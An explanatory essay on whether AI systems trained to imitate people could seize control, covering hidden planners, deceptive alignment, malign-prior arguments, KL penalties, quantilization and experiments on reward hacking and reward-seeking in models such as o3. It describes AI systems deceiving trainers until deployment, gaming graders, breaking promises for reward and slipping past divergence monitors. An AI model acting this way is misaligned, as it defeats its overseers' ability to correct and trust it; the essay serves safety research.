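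In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes (2026) defines continual learning as learning that permanently changes a system's parameters, so that the system grows more competent the longer it runs. He argues that an imitator with fixed parameters would have to reproduce the effects of millions of such changes using only the text in its context window.

In the discussion of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposed training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, and then giving it textbooks on the subject. He predicted that the model could not answer tricky questions that went beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and how to multiply them. But a model passes each new word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many new ideas it can build on one another. A student can spend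 weeks on this, and her brain changes as she learns.

One commenter replied that a model can write notes to itself, so the results from its last layers can re-enter at the first layer as text, which removes the limit on the number of steps. Byrnes answered that the notes are just more textbook for the unchanged model to make sense of from scratch. Another commenter thought the argument applied to the transformer, the standard design for language models, but not to imitation in general. *Prosaic Continual Learning* defends the practical side of the opposing view, that a long context and good memory can replace parameter changes for most purposes.

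A third commenter cited an experiment in which an imitator seemed to improve faster than the learning program it had copied. Byrnes pointed out that the imitator had probably also seen the program's later, better play. He compared it to watching a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game and then winning on your second try, because you have learned how to win without learning how to learn. The commenter conceded that the graph didn't show what he had thought. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, so the main claim remains untested.

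By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and they often completed programming jobs that would take a skilled person more than a day. The general belief that systems built on language models must stay at human level can therefore no longer be defended. Byrnes did not hold that belief, and he warned readers of his post not to infer it. But in March 2026 he did cite, as support for his argument, that language models had not been producing useful new concepts in mathematics. The later proofs make that evidence look weaker, although a proof can also come from combining known ideas in a new way.

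These successes don't refute the claim about pure imitation, because the systems behind them were also trained on rewards. They also don't make Barnett's doubt about godlike powers reassuring, because a developer who finds that imitation has reached its limit can add another kind of learning. Byrnes argues that this would undermine the safety case. A system that keeps learning towards some other objective may stop behaving like the people it first copied. Byrnes's opponent hoped to avoid this with an imitator that learns new things only as a human would, but nobody has shown how to build one.

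### What copying does to the odds

Suppose 1% of people would seize total control if they could, a figure within the very wide range that the evidence on power allows. Suppose also that a company runs 300 imitators, any one of which could take over alone. If each imitates a different person chosen at random, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If all 300 imitate the same randomly chosen person and act alike, the chance is 1%.

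The comparison changes if several imitators have to act together.

| Imitators needed for a takeover | Chance that enough are willing: 300 different people | Chance that enough are willing: 300 copies of one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 2 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 18% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 151 | about 2 in 10²¹⁴ | 1% |

If seizing control takes up to about eight willing imitators, the copies of one person are safer. If it takes more, the mixed group is safer, because it is very unlikely to contain enough willing members. So the best choice of demonstrators depends on where the capability comes from. Variety is dangerous if the capability comes from a password or a tool that any one imitator can use, but it is a strong protection if the capability comes from the combined work of hundreds of imitators.

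Several assumptions can move these figures a long way:

- **The share of willing people.** At one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 300 different people tries falls from 95% to 26%. At one in 10,000 it is 3%.
- **What counts as a copy.** As in the earlier case of the 10,000 office systems, identical programs behave like different people if each makes its own random choice of whom to imitate. The 1% figure requires something that fixes the same person for all of them, such as a shared record of that person's past work. It also requires that person to choose the same way every time.
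- **Shared circumstances.** Suppose that on one day in 20 a message circulates that makes each imitator 20% likely to join a takeover, and that on other days none would. The average is still 1%. On a random day, the chance that at least one is willing is then only 5%, but the chance that at least ten are willing is also about 5%, roughly 50 times the figure in the table.
- **Cooperation.** Copies of a public-spirited person might work together easily. Copies of someone who wants to rule alone might each want to be the ruler. In a mixed group, the unwilling members might report a plot, or a persuasive member might recruit them.
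- **Success.** The first row assumes that anyone who tries will succeed. A commenter on *How dangerous is human-level AI?* imagined a thousand obstacles in the way of a would-be ruler, each with a 1% chance of stopping the attempt. One attempt would then succeed about once in 23,000 times, and a thousand independent attempts would have about a 4% chance of producing a ruler.

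## Checking for a hidden planner inside the imitator

Human restraint is reassuring only if the system really imitates humans. If the office system contained a hidden planner with its own goal, we could learn nothing from the recorded workers' honesty about what the system would do with access to the power grid.

In most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter rebut, some part of an advanced imitator hijacks the rest and uses it to take control. Not everyone who made these arguments thought this outcome likely. Christiano thought his argument was only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build, and the essayist Gwern Branwen thought his scenario was only plausible enough to discuss.

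### Planning in the service of prediction

Good prediction sometimes depends on deciding what to think about. To predict how a clerk will answer a complaint, it helps to recall the clerk's earlier replies and ignore the history of the company. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think". By this argument, some part of an imitator must decide what to think about, with accurate prediction as its goal. That part could predict more accurately with every computer on Earth, so it might try to take them.

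Cohen and Hutter answer that accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that the hidden planner would have no reason to believe it could affect the Earth. In training, its choices only ever change one calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. A model of the world in which its choices affect only that calculation explains all of its experience. A model in which they also affect a computer on Earth needs extra detail and explains nothing more. Knowing a lot about the Earth doesn't supply that detail, because a description of the Earth includes the choice the planner actually makes but not what would happen if it chose differently.

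Yudkowsky pointed out that even a spinning hard drive slightly moves things in the next room. But engineers build computers so that such physical side effects don't matter, and nothing would lead a part of the AI to look for them if it had never encountered one that made a difference.

The rebuttal is weaker if the goal covers many predictions. When the office system is in use, its actions change what it sees next. If the part that directs attention aimed at accuracy over the coming month, it could benefit from making colleagues' work more routine and so easier to predict. Training on recordings doesn't encourage this, because what a recorded worker did next never depended on the system's last prediction. A system that keeps learning while in use would lose that protection.

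Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person working out how to reach a goal must be able to do that kind of reasoning itself. Cohen and Hutter reply that people reason rather lazily, and that predicting them doesn't require ruthless reasoning. They add that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a description of their effects, and returns only a plan. Suppose the system is imitating a manager who wants computers manufactured and can send emails and make payments. The routine returns a list of emails and payments, but these are only numbers in memory until something sends them.

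The office system's keystrokes do go to a real computer, but they carry out the simulated manager's plan, so the system is still imitating. The part of Yudkowsky's point that still holds is that imitation provides a ready-made planning routine. A hidden planner would then need only a goal of its own and a connection to the output, and later training on rewards might supply both.

### Beings inside the hypotheses

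Christiano's 2016 argument concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program as an explanation of its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains that some short programs describe whole universes in which intelligent beings may evolve. These beings might realise that predictors elsewhere give weight to programs like theirs. They could then produce exactly the data that such a predictor has seen, followed by a well-timed false prediction that leads people to build an AI serving the beings' interests.

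Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would first have to choose whose data to produce, presumably by drawing at random from worlds worth influencing. A program that drew from the same worlds directly, without first evolving any beings, would be simpler. If the version with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that such beings produce the data we observe in our own lives.

Christiano had defended the argument in the comments on Cohen's 2021 post *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. He thought the scheme would demand very little of the beings. If they attempted it with a probability of only 1%, the weight of their explanation would fall by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits. They could also write their data where a short program would easily find it, such as in the most energetic events in their universe. By contrast, a program that honestly predicts the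 output of a camera on Earth has to pick out that camera from everything else.

Cohen objected that the beings could not know which features of their universe the program reads out. In his example, 80 unknown instructions have three possibilities each, so a guess has about one chance in 10³⁸ of being right. Christiano answered that they could write in many places at once and ignore those beyond their control.

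In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a long-time sceptic partly accepts the argument. The ideal predictor starts without the information that it runs on a computer, so it assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a machine on an inhabited planet. Beings who care only about influencing decision-makers would explain why the data come from such a machine. But their universe would need simple laws, intelligent life that evolves fairly early, vast computing power, and inhabitants who care a great deal about influencing other universes. The sceptic finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that it fails in practice.

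Real networks are even further from the argument's assumptions, because they can't run simulated universes to predict a keystroke. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* contains a dispute about whether the beings could understand a predictor well enough to control it while using much less computing power than the predictor itself needs. The argument deserves little weight in judging the office system, but it matters more for designs that try to weigh every program, such as the 2022 imitator that asks for help when its models disagree.

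### Playing a character from a story

Branwen's 2022 story doesn't require a hidden planner, because the whole system imitates a character. In the story, an imitator of text starts to treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, and continues it the way such stories usually go. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would happen by default, because people on Earth really did write the training text and nothing would lead an imitator to favour another explanation. They accept that someone could cause it deliberately, as with ChaosGPT, a program whose user told it to destroy humanity. Their answer to that case is that human authors don't know how to take over the real world.

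Developers now do something similar whenever they tell a base model that it is an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much the answer depends on what the model has read about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, changing only the training text about AI. They then asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad option.

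| Training text | Topics the added documents covered | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents on badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents on well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so the 45% is not good evidence that the ordinary model expected AIs to misbehave. But a small amount of text about well-behaved AIs changed the answers strikingly. Stories about people can also have an effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after further training on stories about human characters, the AI assistant sometimes showed those characters' traits.

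Branwen's premise that stories influence how an imitator behaves therefore looks better supported than Cohen and Hutter allowed. Their point about capability still holds for a system that imitates a novelist, but it is weaker for one that combines the knowledge of many people or predicts what a real AI would write.

### Ruthless planning as the simpler explanation

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), by the machine learning researcher David Krueger, argues that because people plan, a flexible learner that imitates their decisions well should learn something close to their planning process, but probably not an exact copy. Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead and an AI that learns to plan without that limit.

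Suppose the office clerks look 30 days ahead. Tidying the supplier list would take ten hours now and save 15 minutes a day. They leave it alone because it would save only seven and a half hours over 30 days. A planner with no limit would do it, because after 40 days the time saved would exceed the time spent. Records of clerks leaving such jobs undone are therefore evidence against the unlimited planner. But if all the consequences of every recorded choice arrived within 30 days, a planner with a 30-day limit and one with no limit would have chosen the same actions. The unlimited planner would then be the simpler explanation, since its description doesn't need to include a limit.

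Cohen and Hutter put the argument more generally. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might mistake careful human work for optimal work. The optimal way to achieve almost anything could begin with taking control of everyone who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to tell human plans from optimal ones. The AI also has to explain all of its data, and a theory in which people always act like people is simpler than one in which they act optimally in three special contexts.

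Krueger and Cohen had already debated this in 2019, while discussing Cohen's household scheme. Cohen thought Krueger was worried about human-like planning towards slightly wrong goals, which Cohen did not expect to end in catastrophe. Krueger replied that he meant planning far better than any human's, which is presumably simpler than human-like planning.

Cohen then imagined a predictor that uses Bayes' rule. For every possible goal, it considers the hypothesis that the person is a ruthless planner pursuing that goal. Each hypothesis implies that the person will take over the world or do something similarly drastic. The recorded person does nothing like this, so Cohen expected the data to rule out all these hypotheses immediately.

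Krueger called this "a very good argument" and said he was still working out how decisive it was. But he was thinking of a neural network, which may not learn as an ideal Bayesian would. He pictured networks learning through a series of "aha" moments and, between them, memorising cases that don't fit. A network might discover planning in one such moment and learn the human limits on planning only later, so for a while it would plan, but not as a human does.

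The danger during this period depends on what the network can do. While it trains on recordings, its outputs are used only to calculate its error, so a ruthless planner that exists for a thousand training steps and then disappears never acts outside training. It would be dangerous if the developers released the system before the planner disappeared, if the system kept learning while in use, or if the planner could avoid being corrected.

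Cohen's argument also has a gap, even for an ideal Bayesian. The data rule out only planners that would already have behaved differently. Suppose the records include 20 occasions when a clerk could have taken €50 unnoticed and didn't. An impatient ruthless planner would almost always have taken the money, so suppose that hypothesis gives restraint a 1% probability each time, compared with 95% for an ordinary human. After 20 occasions, the impatient planner's weight relative to the human's has fallen by a factor of more than 10³⁹. A patient planner would have left the money alone, because being caught might lose it a much bigger opportunity later. If that hypothesis also gives restraint 95%, its weight relative to the human's doesn't change. The lack of a takeover doesn't count against it either, so its weight, like the switching model's, depends on how simple it is.

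However, patience makes the planner less simple. In the records, clerks also forget attachments, take long lunches and are kind to colleagues who are about to leave. A ruthless planner would do all this only as an act. Unless Christiano is right that a short program could generate such an act, the patient planner is more complex than the ordinary person it pretends to be. Krueger's argument from simplicity is therefore strongest for the ruthless planners that the data rule out.

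The simplest account of a person may not be the right one either. A learner provably cannot identify a unique combination of goals and way of planning from behaviour alone, even if it prefers simple explanations. An imitator can copy familiar behaviour without finding the right combination. Two combinations that fit the records equally well may lead to very different actions in an unprecedented situation.

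Krueger said he was quite uncertain how much this matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation might be harmless and that developers could choose types of model that cannot plan in this way. Cohen made a similar point about mistakes in learning people's values. An imitator that treated a person as completely indifferent to human life would be making a very large error, and training corrects large errors most easily.

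### A planner that imitates in training and acts later

Training would have trouble correcting a planner that deliberately imitated people until it was safe to stop. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors described this possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. Applied to an imitator, it has four steps:

1. Training happens to produce a planner with a goal of its own.
2. The planner works out that it is inside a program in training, and that training will change its parameters if it predicts people badly.
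3. It imitates people well during training, so that its goal survives.
4. Once the system is in use, it pursues its goal, and takes control if that would help.

An imitator with a hidden planner inside it could match the records as well as an honest imitator. Hubinger and his co-authors said only that this might happen, and their examples were agents trained on rewards. Cohen and Hutter object that examples of one algorithm can't show what a different one will do.

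The textbook-style *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) states that a planner can arise whenever gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of adjusting parameters, trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. The planner's goal needs to match the training objective only on the training data. The famous example is evolution, which favoured people who left more offspring but produced people who pursue pleasure, love and curiosity. This shows that a process can produce goals that differ from the criterion it selects by. But evolution resembles reward training more than imitation, because it favours whatever succeeds and has no recorded behaviour to match.

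Cohen and Hutter also doubt that the planner would form the beliefs it needs. It would have to expect to exist after the next change to its parameters, and nothing in imitation training requires this. As far as it can tell, the world might begin with an input and end with a prediction. It would also need to regard the slightly altered planner after each update as itself, and no fact about physics settles whether it is. A base model's training data includes a lot about how developers train AI, but it is uncertain whether some part of the model would apply this information to itself when doing so doesn't improve its predictions.

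#### Whether training would wear the planner away

Cohen and Hutter's other rebuttal is that training would gradually destroy the planner. A deceptive network must contain a part that works out what a human would do, or it could not imitate anyone. Suppose a separate planner decides whether to output this part's answer. Throughout training, the planner would have to approve the answer every time. A fixed "yes" would give the same predictions with fewer parameters, and the network could use the spare ones to handle exceptions. Training should therefore replace the planner with a fixed "yes".

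The planner could not easily prevent this. If it outputs no, the predictions get worse and training pushes against it. If it outputs yes, training still adjusts its parameters along with all the others. It cannot cancel a huge number of separate adjustments just by choosing between yes and no.

Cohen and Hutter compare a planner's unused ability to take over the world to a skill that a network is no longer trained on. If a network learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording, and the developers then stop giving it recordings, it gets worse at naming artists as training adapts its parameters to pictures. The planner's ability should fade in the same way.

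Let *g* be the probability that the planner outputs yes, and suppose that its own alternative would never match the recorded action. If *g* is the usual S-shaped function of a score, each training example raises that score in proportion to 1 − *g*. This factor is 0.1 when *g* is 90%, but only 0.0001 when *g* is 99.99%. Training therefore gives almost no direct correction to a planner that outputs yes very reliably.

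If training wears the planner away, it would have to do so mainly through competition for the planner's parameters or through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. At 0.003% a step, a parameter that no longer improves the predictions halves in about 23,000 steps. That is fast enough to matter in a long training run, but the shrinking stops when training ends.

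Cohen and Hutter say that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It works best if the planner and the imitating part use different parameters. Some designs use the same parameters at several points in the calculation, or pass results back through the same layers, so the two may overlap. The argument then applies directly only to the parameters that the planner alone uses. If the planner lies entirely inside the imitating part, they still expect the shared parameters to specialise in imitation, as in the example of pictures and recordings. They put more trust in arguments that hold for any design, because nobody knows what future AI will look like.

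The overlap between imitation and planning could be a serious problem for the argument that training would wear away a hidden planner. To imitate people who plan, a network needs to be able to plan, so imitation would keep most of the planner's machinery in working order. Training would have to remove only the separate goal and the decision about when to stop imitating, which might take up few parameters. The planner might also be useful for directing attention. But neither point explains why imitation would give the network a long-term goal, when the goal of predicting the next action would serve just as well. This is a bigger problem for the deceptive planner hypothesis than the possibility that training would wear the planner away.

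The available experiments test the wearing-away argument only indirectly. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, and this behaviour survived later safety training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the effects of the text about AI also outlasted further training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read extra documents about well-behaved AIs chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Both results count against the idea that training quickly erases whatever it isn't using. But the experiments looked at planted behaviour and general tendencies, and neither experiment tested whether continued imitation would remove a planner.

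### What planning researchers have found in real models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning that a language model does internally, without writing it down. To count as planning, an internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word and must also shape the words that lead up to it. For example, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant".

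Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The smallest always wrote "a", while those with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got the article right. The researchers then changed the internal features that represented the planned word. Switching these features off made successful models worse at choosing "an", and making them five times as strong helped models that had failed. The features were therefore part of how the models chose the article.

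Longer plans were much rarer. Given 985 first lines of rhyming couplets, the larger models found a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified the rhyme early, but they did not construct the second line to lead up to it. People also think of a word before they reach it, so a good imitator should learn this kind of planning, and it is not evidence of a goal beyond the text.

These models had also been trained to follow instructions, so the results don't show exactly what prediction alone produces. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback changes how models represent future text. The base models that Tice and colleagues tested are better evidence about prediction alone. They show that text about AI affects which actions a model predicts for an AI character, but they don't show a planner behind the character.

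Marks and colleagues describe two opposing pictures of what might be behind the assistant character. In one, the language model is like an alien creature wearing a mask, and it plays the assistant for reasons of its own. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulated person and has no aims of its own. They leave open whether further training of the base model adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

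Marks and colleagues give an example that shows how easily an assessor could mistake a character for a hidden planner. Researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the reasoning with a goal of making paperclips and a plan to keep it hidden. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips. Paperclip-making AIs are common in writing about AI takeover, so they think the model produced a likely secret for an AI character. A character's secret goal could still be dangerous if the system acted on it, but changing the character might remove the goal.

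Evidence from reward-trained models belongs in a separate category. If such a model sought reward for its own sake, that would be a reason to worry about what reward training adds, but it wouldn't show that training on prediction alone produces a planner.

### What an assessor could look for

A patient planner would behave well in ordinary tests, so an assessor also has to examine the system's internal workings and its training.

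1. Establish whether every stage of training was imitation, and whether the network reuses parameters or passes results back through the same layers. Cohen and Hutter's rebuttals offer less reassurance if there was reward training or if the planner could share parameters with the part that imitates.
2. Look for information about later actions, and then check whether the system uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a simple reading device, called a probe, can detect from information that changes the output when researchers alter it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later numbers even though the task requires no planning.
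3. Test whether earlier actions serve a later one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as planning only if it represents a future word and also influences the words before it. In the office, an assessor could suppress whatever represents obtaining an administrator's password. If the system then stopped writing friendly emails to the engineer who holds it, those emails were probably part of a plan.
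4. Change the character. A goal that disappears when the system imitates a different worker probably belongs to the first worker. One that stays the same across very different workers is more likely to belong to a hidden planner.
5. Look for anything inside the system that represents whether it is in training or in use. If altering this changes what the system does when it has access to something valuable, the system may be waiting for its chance.
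6. Repeat these checks on versions saved throughout training. Krueger's account predicts that ruthless planning might appear and later give way to human planning, while Hubinger's predicts that a planner could remain behind good imitation.
7. Plant a planner in a small imitator, continue the imitation training and measure how long the planner lasts. Comparing designs with and without shared parameters would test the wearing-away argument directly. It would also test the assessor's tools, because if they can't find a planner that someone planted, their failure to find a natural one counts for little.

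## Accounting for training on rewards

Even if the office system imitated the company's workers perfectly and contained no hidden planner, the company would probably want faster and better work than those workers' average. Companies usually get this by training the system further on rewards, and Cohen and Hutter's argument does not apply to the resulting system. Imitation training corrects departures from what people did, but reward training reinforces whatever scores well. Nothing in the recordings would encourage the system to take over the bank's payment system. But if the system once tried this in training and it cleared invoices faster, the reward would make the system more likely to do it again.

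A reward-trained system could therefore seize control even if θ, the share of people who would do so, were zero. Human restraint matters less the further training has moved the system from the original imitator.

### The penalty for straying

Developers often try to keep the system close with a KL penalty. They save a copy of the imitator and charge the reward-trained system for differing from it. The charge depends on the KL divergence,

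KL(π‖ξ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/ξ(a)],

where π(a) is the probability that the trained system gives to action *a* and ξ(a) is the imitator's probability. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Training then maximises the average reward minus λ times the divergence, where λ is the price per nat. The best policy multiplies each of the imitator's probabilities by e^(r/λ), where *r* is the action's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The table applies this to the invoices.

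| Action | Reward | Imitator | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the number | 0.2 | 70% | 53% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Forward to a manager | 0.4 | 25% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Pay | 1.0 | 5% | 19% | 98% | 100% |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.13 | 2.87 | 3.00 |

The imitator pays one time in 20, so always paying incurs a penalty of ln 20, or about 3 nats. In general, always doing something that the imitator does with probability *p* incurs a penalty of ln(1/p) nats, which is about 14 for a one-in-a-million action. If the imitator would never take an action, the penalty for always taking it is infinite and no reward can outweigh it.

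Cohen and colleagues prove that another common measure, total variation distance, lacks this safeguard. If that distance is limited to 1%, training could still move 1% of the probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the imitation was perfect and no demonstrator would ever take that action.

However, an imitator that learns from data can rarely rule anything out. Suppose a worker would never seize control, the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million chance to seizing control, and the reward-trained system behaves exactly like the imitator. The system's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the worker's divergence from the imitator is about a millionth of a nat. But the system's divergence from the worker is infinite, because the system might do something the worker never would. Developers can therefore keep a system close to a good imitator without keeping it close to the person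 being imitated.

### Why the penalty can fail in a new situation

Cohen and colleagues' main result, Theorem 1, concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every program that might describe the demonstrators. Once an unprecedented event has happened, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and diverges only slightly from this imitator, however safe the demonstrators were. In symbols, for any target *v* below the highest expected value the system could achieve, some policy π achieves more than *v* with

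KL(π‖ξ) ≤ d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h)) bits.

- K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something.
- U is the measure of success, such as the sum of all rewards.
- E is the unprecedented event.
- ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far, *h*.
- d is a small constant for the code that searches for a plan.

(The theorem as printed divides the sum by log 2. The limit in bits comes from the proof.)

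The proof uses switching models like the one described earlier. After the event, each searches for a plan that scores above *v* and carries it out. If Δ is the sum on the right, the switching models need at most Δ extra bits, so they keep at least 2^−Δ of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the high-scoring plan a probability of at least 2^−Δ, and the penalty for always following the plan is at most Δ bits.

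Suppose Δ is 40. The imitator alone would follow the plan about one time in a trillion, but a reward-trained system could follow it every time by diverging from the imitator by 40 bits, or 28 nats. If λ is 0.1, this brings a single penalty of 2.8 points of reward. A plan that earned half a point more on every later step would make up for the penalty in six steps. Over 10,000 steps, the average divergence would be under 0.003 nats a step, so anyone who watched only that average would think the system was imitating almost perfectly.

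The sum has no term for how well the demonstrators behaved or for the amount of training data. More data helps only by making the simplest new event longer to describe, and, as noted earlier, this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps rises only from 0.8 to 1.1 between a million and a trillion steps, yet in the long run even that outgrows this length. The KL limit that would keep the system safe therefore hardly rises with more data.

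The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it or that it would involve seizing control. For that, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the system acts in the real world, that it can secure near-maximal reward permanently only by defeating human control and setting its own reward, and that it is clever enough to realise this.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader objected that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. Another replied that rewards extrapolate further, since people might gladly reward a system for curing malaria even if it took steps they would never have taken themselves. This is a good reply, and it also shows why a penalty is hard to set: a developer who wants unfamiliar solutions has to allow some unfamiliar behaviour.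 A third commenter suggested checking whether behaviour looks normal in a high-level summary as well as word by word. This could help in the office, where each keystroke of a takeover might look ordinary but a one-line description would not.

### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model. They used the base model Mixtral-8x7B to write conversations between a teacher and a student. A second system, which started from the same base model, learned to write the teacher's lines. A separate program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

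They first tried penalising divergence at a fixed rate, but struggled to find a suitable rate. Once the teacher found a strategy that earned high reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a rate high enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. So they built the system to keep total divergence within a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They ran three experiments with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because its teacher learned to earn far less reward than the others.

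With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, which the scoring program gave a neutral 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model predicted more of them, so each further one used very little of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. A budget of 10 nats wasn't enough to change the spacing or ensure that the student kept sending empty replies, but the teacher still used almost all of it trying to establish the pattern.

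GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as an automated judge, compared pairs of conversations. It chose the 20-nat teacher over the base model in 11.3% of comparisons, and the 10-nat teacher over the base model in 15.3%. It rated the base model's teaching as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher's 96% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, a system can always do something that the base model does only about once in 22,000 times (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the reward-trained teacher was more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, but within 10 nats of the model trained to imitate them. That would mean the base model overestimated how often people behave in this simple but strange way, and reward training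 exploited the mistake. Cohen and colleagues didn't count real conversations, so their comparison with people is a plausible guess.

Longer conversations spread the same total budget over more words, which lowered the average divergence per word, but the teacher did not behave more normally. Its silences were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per word.

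They acknowledge that no real system is an ideal Bayesian imitator, and that both the base model and the reward training were too weak to test the theorem directly. They also acknowledge that the experiment did not confirm one part of the argument. In the theorem, the high-scoring plan is simple because "maximise reward" is a short instruction, but silence was simple for a different reason.

A takeover also differs from silence in that it might require thousands of different actions. Silence is the same action repeated, so the base model soon assigns it a high probability. The ideal imitator would soon assign high probabilities to the steps of a takeover too, because its list of models includes one that plans. A neural network that had learned no such model would keep assigning low probabilities to the next step, so the penalty would keep rising.

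Cohen and colleagues propose measuring a system's divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help, which is so far only a theoretical design. As long as its guarantee holds, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so any system within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues also expect any penalty that rules out radically inhuman behaviour to limit how capable the system can become.

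### Limiting each action instead of the average

They mention a closely related approach, quantilization, which Taylor studied in 2016. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together account for a fraction *q* of the person's behaviour. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the person is to take each. With *q* set to 0.01, it behaves like a person on the best 1% of their attempts.

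If a person would take a disastrous action with probability *p*, the quantilizer takes it with probability at most *p*/*q*. In the worst case, the action scores so well that all of its probability falls within the top fraction *q*, and keeping only that fraction multiplies the probability by 1/*q*. At *q* = 0.01, one chance in a million becomes at most one in 10,000.

With this choice, a quantilizer can't make any action more than 100 times as likely, so its KL divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A system limited only by a KL divergence of 4.6 nats could take the same one-in-a-million action about 38% of the time, because a KL limit restricts only an average. The system can make one action vastly more likely if it leaves most of its other behaviour almost unchanged.

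The limit rules nothing out once *p* is as large as *q*. If 1% of people would seize total control, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could do so every time. If the operators want work so good that a person would produce it only once in a million attempts, *q* would have to be about one in a million, and the quantilizer could then seize control every time even if *p* were that small.

Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because a 1 in 10,000 chance per decision becomes a chance of about 63% over 10,000 independent decisions. If a disaster takes three steps and the system picks from the top 1% at each, the factor of 100 applies three times and can raise a one-in-a-million chance to a certainty. Choosing once among complete plans avoids this multiplication, but it requires an accurate estimate of how likely people are to carry out each plan, which the imitator may not have in an unprecedented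 situation.

### What recent models learned from rewards

A system that seeks reward for its own sake would have the motive that Cohen and colleagues assume. This motive is hard to detect because a system that seeks a good score and one that tries to do what its developers intended will act alike whenever the scoring is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

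Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise. A model that ignored its grader would not follow the grader's described preferences in either case.

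They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one run of reward training, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader, though the trend varied between evaluations. Their response to disagreements that did not involve a grader changed comparatively little. A separate model deliberately trained to cheat for reward shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

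These results suggest that reward training can teach a model to care about its score at the expense of what its developers want, but they don't establish that it would seize control to protect that score. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model might stop behaving well once no grader was present. A system with total control would be in that position, because nobody could mark it down. They also warn that, in the extreme case, the model might try to seize the process that produces its rewards.

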